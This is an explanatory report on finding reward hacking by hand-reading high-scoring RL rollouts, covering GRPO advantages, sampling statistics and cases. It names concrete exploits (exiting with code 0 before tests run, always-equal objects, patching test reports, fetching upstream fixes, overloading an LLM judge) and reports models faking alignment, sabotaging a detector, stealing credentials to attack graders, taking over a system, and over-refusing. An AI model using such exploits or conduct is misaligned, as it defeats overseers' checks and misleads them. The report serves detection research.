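# Reading sampled high-reward rollouts by hand to find reward hacking in language model training

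## Rollouts, rewards and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to teach large language models to write software, solve mathematics problems and operate tools. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and sometimes a model learns to raise the score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. One way to catch it is to have people read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts at intervals during training, because successful reward hacking produces high scores.

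The policy is the language model in training. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including its written reasoning, tool calls and final answer; many developers say "transcript" or "episode" instead. An environment is a task together with the tools the policy may use and the program or model that scores its rollouts. The score a rollout receives is the proxy reward.

### The training loop on one coding task

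Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The environment has a set of tests, each of which calls the function on a list and compares the result with the right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal scorer for tasks like this. It saves the policy's code in a temporary directory next to the tests and runs the tests, without inspecting the code itself. If the test process finishes with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, the reward is 1.0. If a test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds, the reward is 0.0.

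The policy attempts the task several times over, and the attempts differ because language models sample their words with some randomness. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each rollout with the others in its group. *RePO* (2025) gives the formula for what GRPO calls the advantage of a rollout:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

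If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the passing rollouts more likely and the failing ones less likely, within limits on how far one step may go. Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of a reference model. A training run repeats this loop over many tasks and steps, each time starting from the slightly changed policy.

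Suppose that one of the two passing rollouts computes a median and the other contains a line that ends the process with exit code 0 before any test has run. Both get a reward of 1.0 and an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces both. This trick is one of three that Golechha, Black and Bloom deliberately left open in their coding environments at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Another is to return an object whose equality check always returns true, so it matches any correct answer. The third is to add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

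Training reinforces cheating more strongly when tasks are hard. If seven honest attempts in a group fail and the eighth passes by cheating, the cheat's advantage rises to about +2.65. Golechha and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. They got more consistent cheating after they moved to harder programming problems, filtered so that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists tasks that nobody can solve without cheating among the training defects that contribute most to misbehaviour in its Claude models.

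### Where the reward comes from

The scorer above is a programmatic check, a fixed program that runs tests or compares a final answer with a known one. Such checks are objective but narrow. One that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that people often assume such checks are robust because they are objective.

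For tasks without a checkable answer, developers can train a reward model. People choose the better output in each pair, and a separate network learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score, which then serves as the reward. The policy can exploit whatever tended to win those people's approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores outputs against written criteria, in place of the trained predictor. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with such a judge, using 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. Judging 50 training steps cost about $12. The policy might learn to produce outputs that only this judge scores highly, so the team regenerated the answers and had a different model grade them. This test also showed a gain, but the team called it inconclusive because it changed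 both the answers and the judge.

Real training often mixes these sources. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose reward combines test outcomes with a judge's assessment, because tests alone missed bad habits such as skipping regression tests after a fix.

The source of the reward affects what a reader of rollouts has to look for. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, relays a distinction from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a policy can hack an automated grader outright but can only flatter or massage a grader that works from a loose rubric. If that is right, cheating on programmatic checks should be easier to recognise, because a rollout either contains a line that overwrites a test file or doesn't. Flattery comes in degrees, so the reader has to decide how much is too much.

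### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The true reward is the one the designers would have written down if they could. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, across the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. A real training run covers only a small part of that set, so the theorem doesn't show that every run will go wrong, but it does mean that developers cannot count on designing a proxy that rules out reward hacking.

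*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Reward hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

Both definitions concern averages over everything a policy does, but someone reading rollouts sees only single attempts. This report therefore uses developers' simpler working definition, in which reward hacking is gaining proxy reward without doing the task as intended. An exploit is one particular way of doing this, such as the early exit above. This definition can disagree with the other two. For example, suppose a policy used to solve 40% of its tasks honestly, and now solves 60% honestly and cheats on another 5%. Under *Correlated Proxies* it is not reward hacking, because it has improved on its starting point, but a reader will still find exploits in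 its rollouts and will want to know about them before the 5% grows.

Cassidy Laidlaw, who worked on that definition, acknowledges in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) that with reward hacking "you kind of know it when you see it", and gives a boat race as an example.

The race comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing, and they put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went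 the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to rewards given along the way, which were meant to help the agent but changed which strategy was best.

A few seconds of video are enough to see that the agent had not become better than people at boat racing, although its score alone suggested that it had. This is a simple example of why it helps to look at behaviour as well as the score. The problem was unusually easy to spot, since it takes no expertise to notice a burning boat going in circles. A language model's exploit may be harder to find because it can be one line in a long rollout.

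### Why it matters to find exploits early

The training loop is part of the reason. While an exploit is rare, training can still reinforce honest solutions. Once the policy cheats in every rollout of a group, every reward is 1.0 and equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. *RePO* notes this loss of signal as a general weakness of GRPO. When the cause is an exploit, the rewards no longer push the policy back towards honest work, and the score stays at its maximum.

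Late discovery also wastes training. Developers can restart from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) that predates the exploit, but they lose the training done since then. Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview for this reason in February 2026.

More seriously, a policy may learn something broader than the exploit. Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* tested this by giving a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then training it in real programming environments, where it cheated. According to The Decoder's article *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting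 misalignment. Further training on human feedback fixed its behaviour in chat but left it misaligned in programming work. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it.

Outsiders could not check this directly, because Anthropic's models and environments are private. In March 2026 Golechha and colleagues published a reproduction with openly available models of four sizes, from 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one setting they described the exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, then left the exploits out of the prompt.

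The cheating reproduced well. In the prompted setting, all four models learned it under most values of the KL penalty; in the document setting, only the two Olmo models did. The wider misalignment was less consistent. One of the worst models had an aggregate misalignment score of 12.8%, but most of that came from a single evaluation, Frame Colleague, on which it misbehaved 65% of the time. On the other three evaluations it stayed at or below 5.5%. For two of the models, the synthetic documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to attribute all of the later misalignment to the cheating. The team used a small set of exploits that a model can memorise, and they suspect that a more varied set would generalise further.

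In one of their side results, policies trained with a higher KL penalty often reasoned in writing about how to solve the problem properly and then submitted an exploit anyway. They compared only a couple of pairs of runs and make no firm claim about the cause. A reader who skims the reasoning and skips the submitted code would mistake such a rollout for an honest one.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, August 2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a large Claude model that Anthropic trained on 80 real training environments. In each one, monitoring had caught a policy cheating or reviewers had found that the environment could be hacked. One test simulated a real incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Hacker-Opus stole credentials, used Hugging Face to look for the answer key and tried to take over the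 grader. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

When there was no evidence of a grader, Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage in the same model, and they write that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural evaluations that the model is misaligned. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the model refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, as a normal Claude model would, until the researchers added a prompt saying that its answer would be graded and put a visible grader in its surroundings.

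This is a narrower kind of damage than the 2025 study described, and the two findings are not easy to reconcile. The training also used deliberately bad environments, with another language model simulating the results of every tool call, so it doesn't show how a normal training run would turn out. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the sole cause of misalignment. But all three studies found that models readily learn exploits when the environment allows it, and each found at least some harmful behaviour beyond the exploit.

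### Two practices that resemble it

People also read model outputs to rate them, which is easily confused with searching for exploits. Raters produce training data. Their preferences go into a reward model, or their annotations teach a judge, as in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, where people marked which rubric criteria each past rollout had triggered. Their verdicts become part of the proxy reward, and the policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. Someone who reads for exploits checks the proxy reward from outside. Developers usually use the findings to make a decision about the environment or the run, such as repairing the tests, dropping the task or going back to an earlier checkpoint. If they fed those verdicts straight back as reward, training would reward the policy for hiding its exploits from the reader. Anthropic adapted a new automated classifier for its training environments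 in a way meant to avoid rewarding such evasion.

Testers of a finished model instead write new situations and see what it does in them, usually shortly before release, so they learn only about the situations they thought to include. Hacker-Opus would have passed many such tests. Similarly, after four incidents in which production Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Training rollouts have an advantage here because they always include a grader, and Hacker-Opus misbehaved when a grader was present. But they don't always reveal why a model misbehaves. Anthropic searched its training transcripts for the biased reasoning behind those incidents and found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a root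 cause.

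## How a manual review is done

A training run produces far more rollouts than anyone can read. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run that made an estimated 199,662 calls to its scorer, a program that checks proofs about code. According to Auriel's practitioner's guide to reading rollouts, *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, reading ten takes around 90 minutes. At that rate, a person can read about fifty in a working day, so much of the method is choosing which rollouts to read.

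### Why readers start with high scores

An exploit that works raises the score, so exploits are more common among high-scoring rollouts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts at the median task pass the tests, and 20 of those 200 pass by ending the process early. The exploit appears in 2% of all rollouts but in 10% of the passing ones, so someone who reads only passing rollouts will see it five times as often. This benefit shrinks as the policy improves. If 900 of the 1,000 pass and 20 of those cheat, the exploit appears in 2.2% of passing rollouts, compared with 2% of all rollouts.

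High scores also matter because training reinforces the behaviour behind them, except when every attempt in a group gets the same score. Such ties can be very common. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained on outcomes alone got no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps. To see what the policy is learning, it makes sense to rank rollouts by advantage, or to pick the passes from groups in which most attempts failed. Those groups also tend to come from hard tasks, where cheating gains the most reward.

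*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using an independent checker to decide which outputs were hacks. Hacking was more common among samples whose proxy reward had risen with training than among all samples. The strongest version of this result comes from only some of the settings tested, and it concerns gains in proxy reward, which are not quite the same as high proxy reward.

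In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Kyle Corbitt, founder of the model-training company OpenPipe, argues that a policy that has found a trick will use it as often as possible, so even a random sample taken after 50 or 100 steps will probably contain it. His experience is with narrow tasks, where one trick can work everywhere. By contrast, the research group EleutherAI reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to get policies to hack through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. A random sample is much more likely to miss an exploit that stays within a few tasks.

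### Logging the run and drawing the sample

For each rollout, the log should hold the task prompt, every message and tool call, the final output and the score, along with the environment and training step. In Auriel's example, a coding agent tried to fix an error about forward slashes in variable names. The record contains 185 messages and two test results. The attempt passed the tests the model had written but failed the reference tests. It would have looked like a success if the log had included only the first result.

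The log also needs a separate entry for each part of the reward, because a rise in one part can hide a fall in another if only the total is recorded. In *How to Train Your Agent*, a talk about an assistant that answers questions from a user's email, Corbitt (2025) mentions about eight small bonuses on top of the reward for a right answer, including one for using fewer turns.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a planted exploit. The company, which hosts reinforcement learning runs, trained a small Llama model to write short texts under rules such as "no commas". It also rewarded the model, without telling it, for using an unrelated word such as "silver":

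combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

Here w is the weight of the hidden part of the reward. If w = 0.3, a policy that starts putting the word into every text raises its combined reward from 0.56 to 0.79, even if its visible reward drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The higher total looks like progress, but a sudden fall in the visible reward is a good reason to check what else the policy is being rewarded for.

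Developers should then sample each environment and checkpoint separately, because many exploits depend on a weakness in one environment or type of task. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports an exploit found only in search scenarios, where success requires a single write action. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into that action, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and led it to approve wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this. These rollouts would have made up a smaller share of a sample pooled across all scenario types.

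For each environment and checkpoint, the reader takes some high-scoring rollouts and some random ones. The number depends on how rare an exploit the review is meant to catch. The random rollouts show ordinary behaviour at that stage. Corbitt's team also reads a few low-scoring rollouts with its customers, which helps to find good work that the judge scored too low.

The rest of the sample goes to cases that look odd for other reasons, such as a jump in score. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) recommends investigating any change of more than 30% in average output length from the level before reinforcement learning. He says changes in length often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures.

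The reward curve alone cannot show whether a model is reward hacking, so a better cue is a second measure of the same work that training does not optimise. In the simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), correctness eventually fell while the verifier accepted more and more answers, and the same training record was compatible with several different histories of correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* ran an exact scorer in the background while the policy trained on a weakened one. In one run, the proxy reward on held-out problems ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Developers seldom have an exact scorer, and would train on it if they did, but they can apply reference tests or a stronger judge to a sample.

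A disagreement between two measures doesn't prove reward hacking. In the formal verification run, the final checkpoint scored 0.752 on training rollouts but only 0.539 on validation problems. The policy had gone through its training data about 13 times, so overfitting could explain much of that gap, and the team inspected the outputs to check whether the gains were genuine. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a panel of reference judges. Even with a strong training judge, the panel disagreed with 15–21% of newly credited points on medical tasks and 19–28% on science tasks, with no upward trend. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and an increase over training is more informative than the level itself.

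### Reading a rollout

The reader needs the task and the scoring code open alongside the rollout, because an exploit can look like routine work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a task to repair an old version of pytest, a testing library. The agent installed pytest 5.4.3, a routine step in programming, and read its source. That newer release already contained the fix, so the agent could look up the answer. In other tasks it downloaded the corrected file from GitHub or read the change history of the bug report.

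Before training, the MiMo team checks coding tasks with an auditing agent, whose method would also suit a human reader. The agent first sets out what a correct solution requires and whether the tests capture it. It then judges the submitted code and the conversation log against that standard, and only afterwards compares its verdict with the reward. A person who works in this order is less likely to be influenced by a perfect score. Golechha and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should also read the submitted code, not just the reasoning.

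The first item on Auriel's ten-point checklist is whether the model earned its score. A right answer might instead come from a web search that the task didn't allow, from the grader's memory or from luck. Another item is whether a person could solve the task with only the context the model had. If a person couldn't, the task is at fault, and more training on it will do harm. The reader also notes anything they have never seen before, even if it seems minor.

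### From one suspicious rollout to a count

Once readers suspect an exploit, they write down what the policy did, which weakness it used and where in the rollout it happened. They can then use this description to search all the logs. For the early exit in the median task, they would search the submitted code for calls that end the process. For the pytest case, they would search for installations of the package under repair. This gives a better estimate of the exploit's prevalence than a sample of fifty could.

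The search gives only an estimate. It can overcount, since a model that asks which versions of a package exist may or may not go on to copy a fix, so somebody has to read a few of the hits. The search also misses variants. Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that when the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

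Running the same search on earlier checkpoints shows when the exploit began to spread and which checkpoint is safe to go back to. The search should include the model from before reinforcement learning because, as *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a policy may have been hacking from the start without training correcting it, or training may have created the behavior.

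When an exploit is still very rare, the old logs may contain no examples of it. EleutherAI has tried to find exploits at this stage by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploits and using the copy's reasoning to steer the original towards them. The method could serve as a warning, but early in training it underestimates the rate of exploits by orders of magnitude.

The description of an exploit usually makes clear what to repair. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), coding agents found the reference solution in the history stored by Git, a version-control system. The developers disabled Git commands, hid the history folder and blocked network access except to approved services. Tracing a cause can take longer than the repair. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI reports that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality had favoured mentions of goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI removed the reward,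 but the next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins unusually often as soon as they tested it.

### Reading at intervals

Finding no reward hacking early in a run is weak evidence that later checkpoints are free of it. In Prime Intellect's experiment with the word "silver", the share of outputs containing it rose from almost none to about half in roughly 20 steps. A team that read samples every 50 steps could miss the entire rise and first see the behavior after it was established.

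The company ran another version in which the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different hidden word each time. Hidden words took over sooner if the model already used them often.

| Hidden word | Share of outputs with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
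| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Before training, "Tuesday" appeared in about one story in 640. That figure may rest on a single story, since the percentages all fit a count out of 640. Someone reading fifty stories at that point would have had little chance of seeing the word, and even less of thinking it important. A reward for one fixed word is also a simpler target than most real exploits.

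Comparing early rollouts with late ones also reveals changes that no single output can show. A mention of Tuesday is unremarkable in one forest story but a sign of a problem when it appears in almost half of them. Even a reader who didn't know the hidden word might have noticed a change, because adventure stories also displaced fairy tales, and "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives a subtler example from a task in which the policy explains decisions by citing features. One late explanation cited eight features where three were enough. This might pass for thoroughness on its own, but the team compared average behaviour in the first and last 20 steps, which let them check whether the number of citations was growing.

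Corbitt told The Cognitive Revolution that he usually starts reading outputs before any training. He has a judge score a batch, reads a few high and low scorers with the customer, and adjusts the judge's instructions. Then he trains for 30 or 40 steps, stops and reads again. After three to eight such rounds, he lets the run continue for hundreds or thousands of steps. His runs cost from a few dozen to a few hundred dollars, so he can always start over. From outside the largest developers, he guesses that exploits in their models are still fairly easy to detect, but may be too expensive to fix once a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars has ended.

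### Three cases

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the number of characters by which the summary missed that length, so a summary of 20 characters scored 0 and one of 50 characters scored −30. The reward did not depend on the post's content. The reward and its spread levelled off before the policy had gone through 1% of the data.

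The logged outputs were random numbers that filled the 256-token limit. All eight attempts at each prompt had the same length and therefore the same reward, which left only the KL penalty to optimise. The policy's drift from the original model had risen sharply during the collapse, then fell back to about 0.05, far below the 0.5 that von Csefalvay treats as a warning. Anyone who checked only the drift later in the run would have seen nothing wrong.

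The policy gained no proxy reward (an output of 256 characters scores −236), so this was not reward hacking in the sense used here, despite the post's title. The author doesn't explain why a reward for brevity led to outputs of maximum length. The suggested remedies are a larger model, a lower length limit and a judge that penalises incoherent text, but the author doesn't report testing any of them. The case does show how reading rollouts can identify a failure that is unclear from the curves.

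The other two cases come from Corbitt's talk, though neither involves the email assistant. An engineer on his team was training a model to play Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. The score stayed low until about step 40 and then rose sharply, and the engineer announced that the model had solved the game. The team then looked at the outputs and found that the model was putting every word into every group. This earned a perfect score because the scorer never checked that a group contained only four words. Corbitt doesn't say how the team fixed the problem, but a check on group size would prevent this exploit.

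In the last case, Corbitt himself was training a model to write titles for Hacker News, a site where users vote on links. He had trained a reward model on about 100,000 posts to predict votes from a post's title and text. At first the titles improved, and he saw the policy pick up the site's habits, such as capitalising only the first letter. Then the predicted score jumped from around 3 to around 180. The policy was now giving every post the same title, about Google laying off most of its workforce.

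Any one of those titles would have looked like a strong headline and probably would have attracted votes, as the reward model predicted. The problem was obvious only to someone who read several together or compared a title with its post. Corbitt added an LLM judge that gave a score of zero to any title with claims the post didn't support, and training then went well. His two accounts differ on details, evidently because he was telling the story from memory. The jump comes at about step 1,200 in the talk and about step 100 in the later interview, and the Google layoff figure is 80% in the talk and 75% in the interview.

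All three failures were blatant, and in each case the curve gave people a reason to read the rollouts. People retell cases like these because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often reading catches less obvious failures.

### What high scores leave out

Some exploits earn only middling scores. If seven attempts at a hard task score 0.2 and an eighth uses a trick to reach 0.5, the eighth has an advantage of about +2.65. A single pass alongside seven failures would have the same advantage, so training reinforces the trick just as strongly. But if attempts at easier tasks regularly score 0.9, a sample of the highest scores will never include the trick. Ranking the attempts within each task's group would bring it up.

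Rewards that favour caution create a similar gap. Corbitt's email assistant lost much less reward for saying it didn't know than for giving a wrong answer. He reports that this reduced made-up answers, and mentions no bad effects. In principle, though, a policy could exploit such a rule by giving up on every difficult question, and those rollouts would get rewards in the middle of the range. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* documents a related behaviour, in which policies refuse harmless or ambiguous requests because the reward makes refusal safer.

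A sample of high-reward rollouts also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, since they add nothing to the score. Rogero cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The analysis found two successful attempts to recover the answer key and sixteen failed ones. This was an evaluation, not a training run, but a review limited to successful cheating would have missed most of the attempts.

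Finally, a policy can do harm that has no effect on its score. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other, and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. Some of this may have helped the models with their tasks, but sending a message or taking over an account need not change the reward. Readers may find such behaviour by reading random samples, or by searching the logs of all rollouts, whatever their score, for actions that no task should require.

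## What a sample of a given size can detect

A reader who finds nothing wrong in fifty rollouts has ruled out some exploits but not others, depending mainly on how common each one is. The reader can use simple probability to calculate how common an exploit would have to be for the sample to rule it out.

### The chance of finding an exploit

Let p be the prevalence of an exploit among the rollouts that the reader draws from, and let s be the detection rate, the share of real exploits that the reader recognises. A randomly drawn rollout contains the exploit with probability p, and the reader then recognises it with probability s. One read therefore produces a find with probability sp and no find with probability 1 − sp. If the reads are independent, n of them all come up empty with probability (1 − sp)^n, so:

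chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − sp)^n

Vets use this formula to decide how many animals to test before they declare a region free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that proof of absence would take a perfect test on every animal. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection that they want to be able to detect. Someone planning a review of rollouts has to make the same choice, because no sample is large enough to detect every possible exploit.

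Suppose an exploit appears in 0.05% of rollouts, or one in 2,000, which is the order of magnitude that some developers report from production training. A run of 200,000 rollouts would contain about 100 of them. For a 95% chance of at least one find, the reader needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sp)

With p = 0.0005 and a perfect reader (s = 1), this comes to about 5,990 random reads, or about 120 working days at fifty rollouts a day.

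The formula assumes there are no false positives. Meletis and colleagues note that vets usually assume this too, because they retest every positive animal until they have confirmed or dismissed the case. The assumption is also reasonable for rollouts if somebody checks each suspicious one before counting it.

### What a clean sample rules out

After reading n rollouts without a find, the reader can turn the formula round and ask how common the exploit could still be. The usual upper limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − sp)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − sp) = −2.996. For small values, ln(1 − sp) is close to −sp, so:

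95% upper limit on sp ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They were writing for surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. With fifty clean reads, the upper limit is 3/50, or 6%. That limit applies to sp, the prevalence of exploits times the share the reader recognises. If that share is only 70%, prevalence could be as high as 8.6%.

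A report of "0% of rollouts contained exploits" would be misleading if it were based on a sample, because the unread rollouts could still contain some. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a way to estimate how many records in a collection match a criterion, makes this point about samples with no matches, where a naive interval would run from zero to zero. A large sample with no matches can still be strong evidence that matches are rare. If 1% of records matched, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no matches only about once in 23,000 tries.

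The probability that an environment has no exploit, given a sample in which none was found, depends on what the team believed beforehand, so it should not be confused with the 95% in the rule of three. Suppose the team thought it equally likely that the environment was clean or that 0.5% of its high-scoring rollouts contained an exploit. Reading 50 rollouts and finding no exploit would lower the probability of an exploit only from 50% to 44%, while reading 600 and finding none would lower it to below 5%.

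Clean samples are stronger evidence about common exploits than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for safety tests of AI models by comparing the probability of a clean result under two rates of harm. A team that has repaired an environment can use the same calculation to judge whether the repair halved an exploit's prevalence. Halving a prevalence of 10% makes fifty clean reads in a row about 15 times as likely, but halving a prevalence of 1% makes them only about 1.3 times as likely. In Kaur's figures for the 1% case, it takes 138 clean trials to shift the odds by a factor of two and 458 to shift them by a factor of ten.

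A single find is clear evidence that the exploit exists but weak evidence of how common it is. One exploit in fifty reads suggests a rate of 2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.05% to about 11%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* describes the same asymmetry in veterinary testing. If every test is negative, vets can conclude that prevalence is below their chosen threshold, but one positive test does not show that it is above. The lower limit is particularly hard to raise. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), exact intervals for rare harmful outputs often start at zero unless the sample is extremely large. This is one more reason to search the logs after a first find instead of estimating prevalence from the sample.

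### How much it helps to read high scores

Suppose that every instance of the exploit in the example is among the top-scoring tenth of rollouts. Prevalence there is ten times as high, at 0.5%, and about 600 reads give the same 95% chance as 5,990 random ones. More generally, if the high-scoring group makes up a fraction f of all rollouts and contains a fraction c of the exploits:

prevalence among high scores = p × c / f

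Reading only the highest-reward fraction f of rollouts multiplies the prevalence of reward hacking by at most 1/f. With pass/fail scoring and an 80% pass rate, the reader can't pick out a top tenth because all the passes are tied. Prevalence among the passes then rises from 0.05% to at most 0.0625%. On hard tasks with a 5% pass rate, such as the ones Golechha and colleagues used, it could rise from 0.05% to 1%.

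| Rollouts the reader draws from | Prevalence there | Detection rate | Reads for a 95% chance | Days at fifty a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 0.05% | 1 | 5,990 | 120 |
| Passes, 80% pass rate | 0.0625% | 1 | 4,790 | 96 |
| Top tenth, holding half the exploits | 0.25% | 1 | 1,200 | 24 |
| Top tenth, holding all the exploits | 0.5% | 0.7 | 855 | 17 |
| Top tenth, holding all the exploits | 0.5% | 1 | 600 | 12 |
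| Passes, 5% pass rate | 1% | 1 | 299 | 6 |

Vets call this approach risk-based sampling, and test the animals most likely to be infected. The sample size depends partly on estimates of each group's relative risk and share of the population (Stevenson, 2021, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*). For rollouts, the relative risk is usually a guess. If the top tenth of rollouts by reward holds only a tenth of the exploits, reading it is no better than reading at random, and if it holds fewer, it is worse. High-scoring rollouts alone can't reveal this, because the missing exploits are in the rollouts nobody has read.

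These figures assume a very large pool of logged rollouts. In a small pool, reading rollouts without repeats gives a higher chance of finding an exploit. For example, if a checkpoint produced only 1,000 high-scoring rollouts and five are exploits, reading 600 different ones gives a 99% chance of finding at least one exploit, compared with 95% by the formula. The higher figure applies only to finding exploits in that log. The formula is still appropriate for judging how often the policy would use the exploit in new attempts.

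### When the reader misses an exploit

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any trial that reports no harmful events. How thorough were the methods for detecting them? How many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? Reports on rollouts usually cover the second question better than the first, because counting the rollouts read is easy. Studies of how often people miss errors, discussed later, give some idea of realistic detection rates.

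The row with a detection rate of 0.7 also relies on the generous assumption that misses are independent, so a reader who overlooks one instance still has a 70% chance of catching the next. This is plausible for lapses of attention but not for gaps in knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a Python object can redefine its own equality check may miss that exploit every time.

Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance that the reader can recognise this kind of exploit at all. The chance of finding an example after 855 reads is then 69%, not 95%, and it cannot exceed 70% however many rollouts that person reads. A second reader with different expertise would help more than further reading by the first.

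### Exploits that spread and exploits that stay rare

Most teams will read closer to 50 high-scoring rollouts than 600. A reader who never misses an exploit has a 5% chance of finding one in 50 rollouts if it appears in 0.1% of high-scoring rollouts, a 40% chance if it appears in 1%, and a 99.5% chance if it appears in 10%. An exploit's prevalence can change during training, so the chance of finding it in a sample of 50 can range from very low to nearly certain depending on when the sample is taken.

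EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on examples of some kinds of exploit and measured how often it used other kinds at eight checkpoints. The rate rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 1.1% at the fourth, 6.6% at the fifth and 61% at the last. Reading fifty random rollouts at each of these checkpoints would have given about a 1%, 42%, 97% and nearly 100% chance, respectively, of finding an exploit. Reading fifty at each of the first four checkpoints would have given a combined chance of 61%, even though none of those four samples was likely to contain an exploit alone.

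The model learned from examples here rather than rewards, so the speed of the increase is only weak evidence of what happens in reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also make a successful exploit much more common, as Prime Intellect found with its planted word "silver". Small samples work well for catching exploits like these, because a team that misses one at first will probably find it once it has spread.

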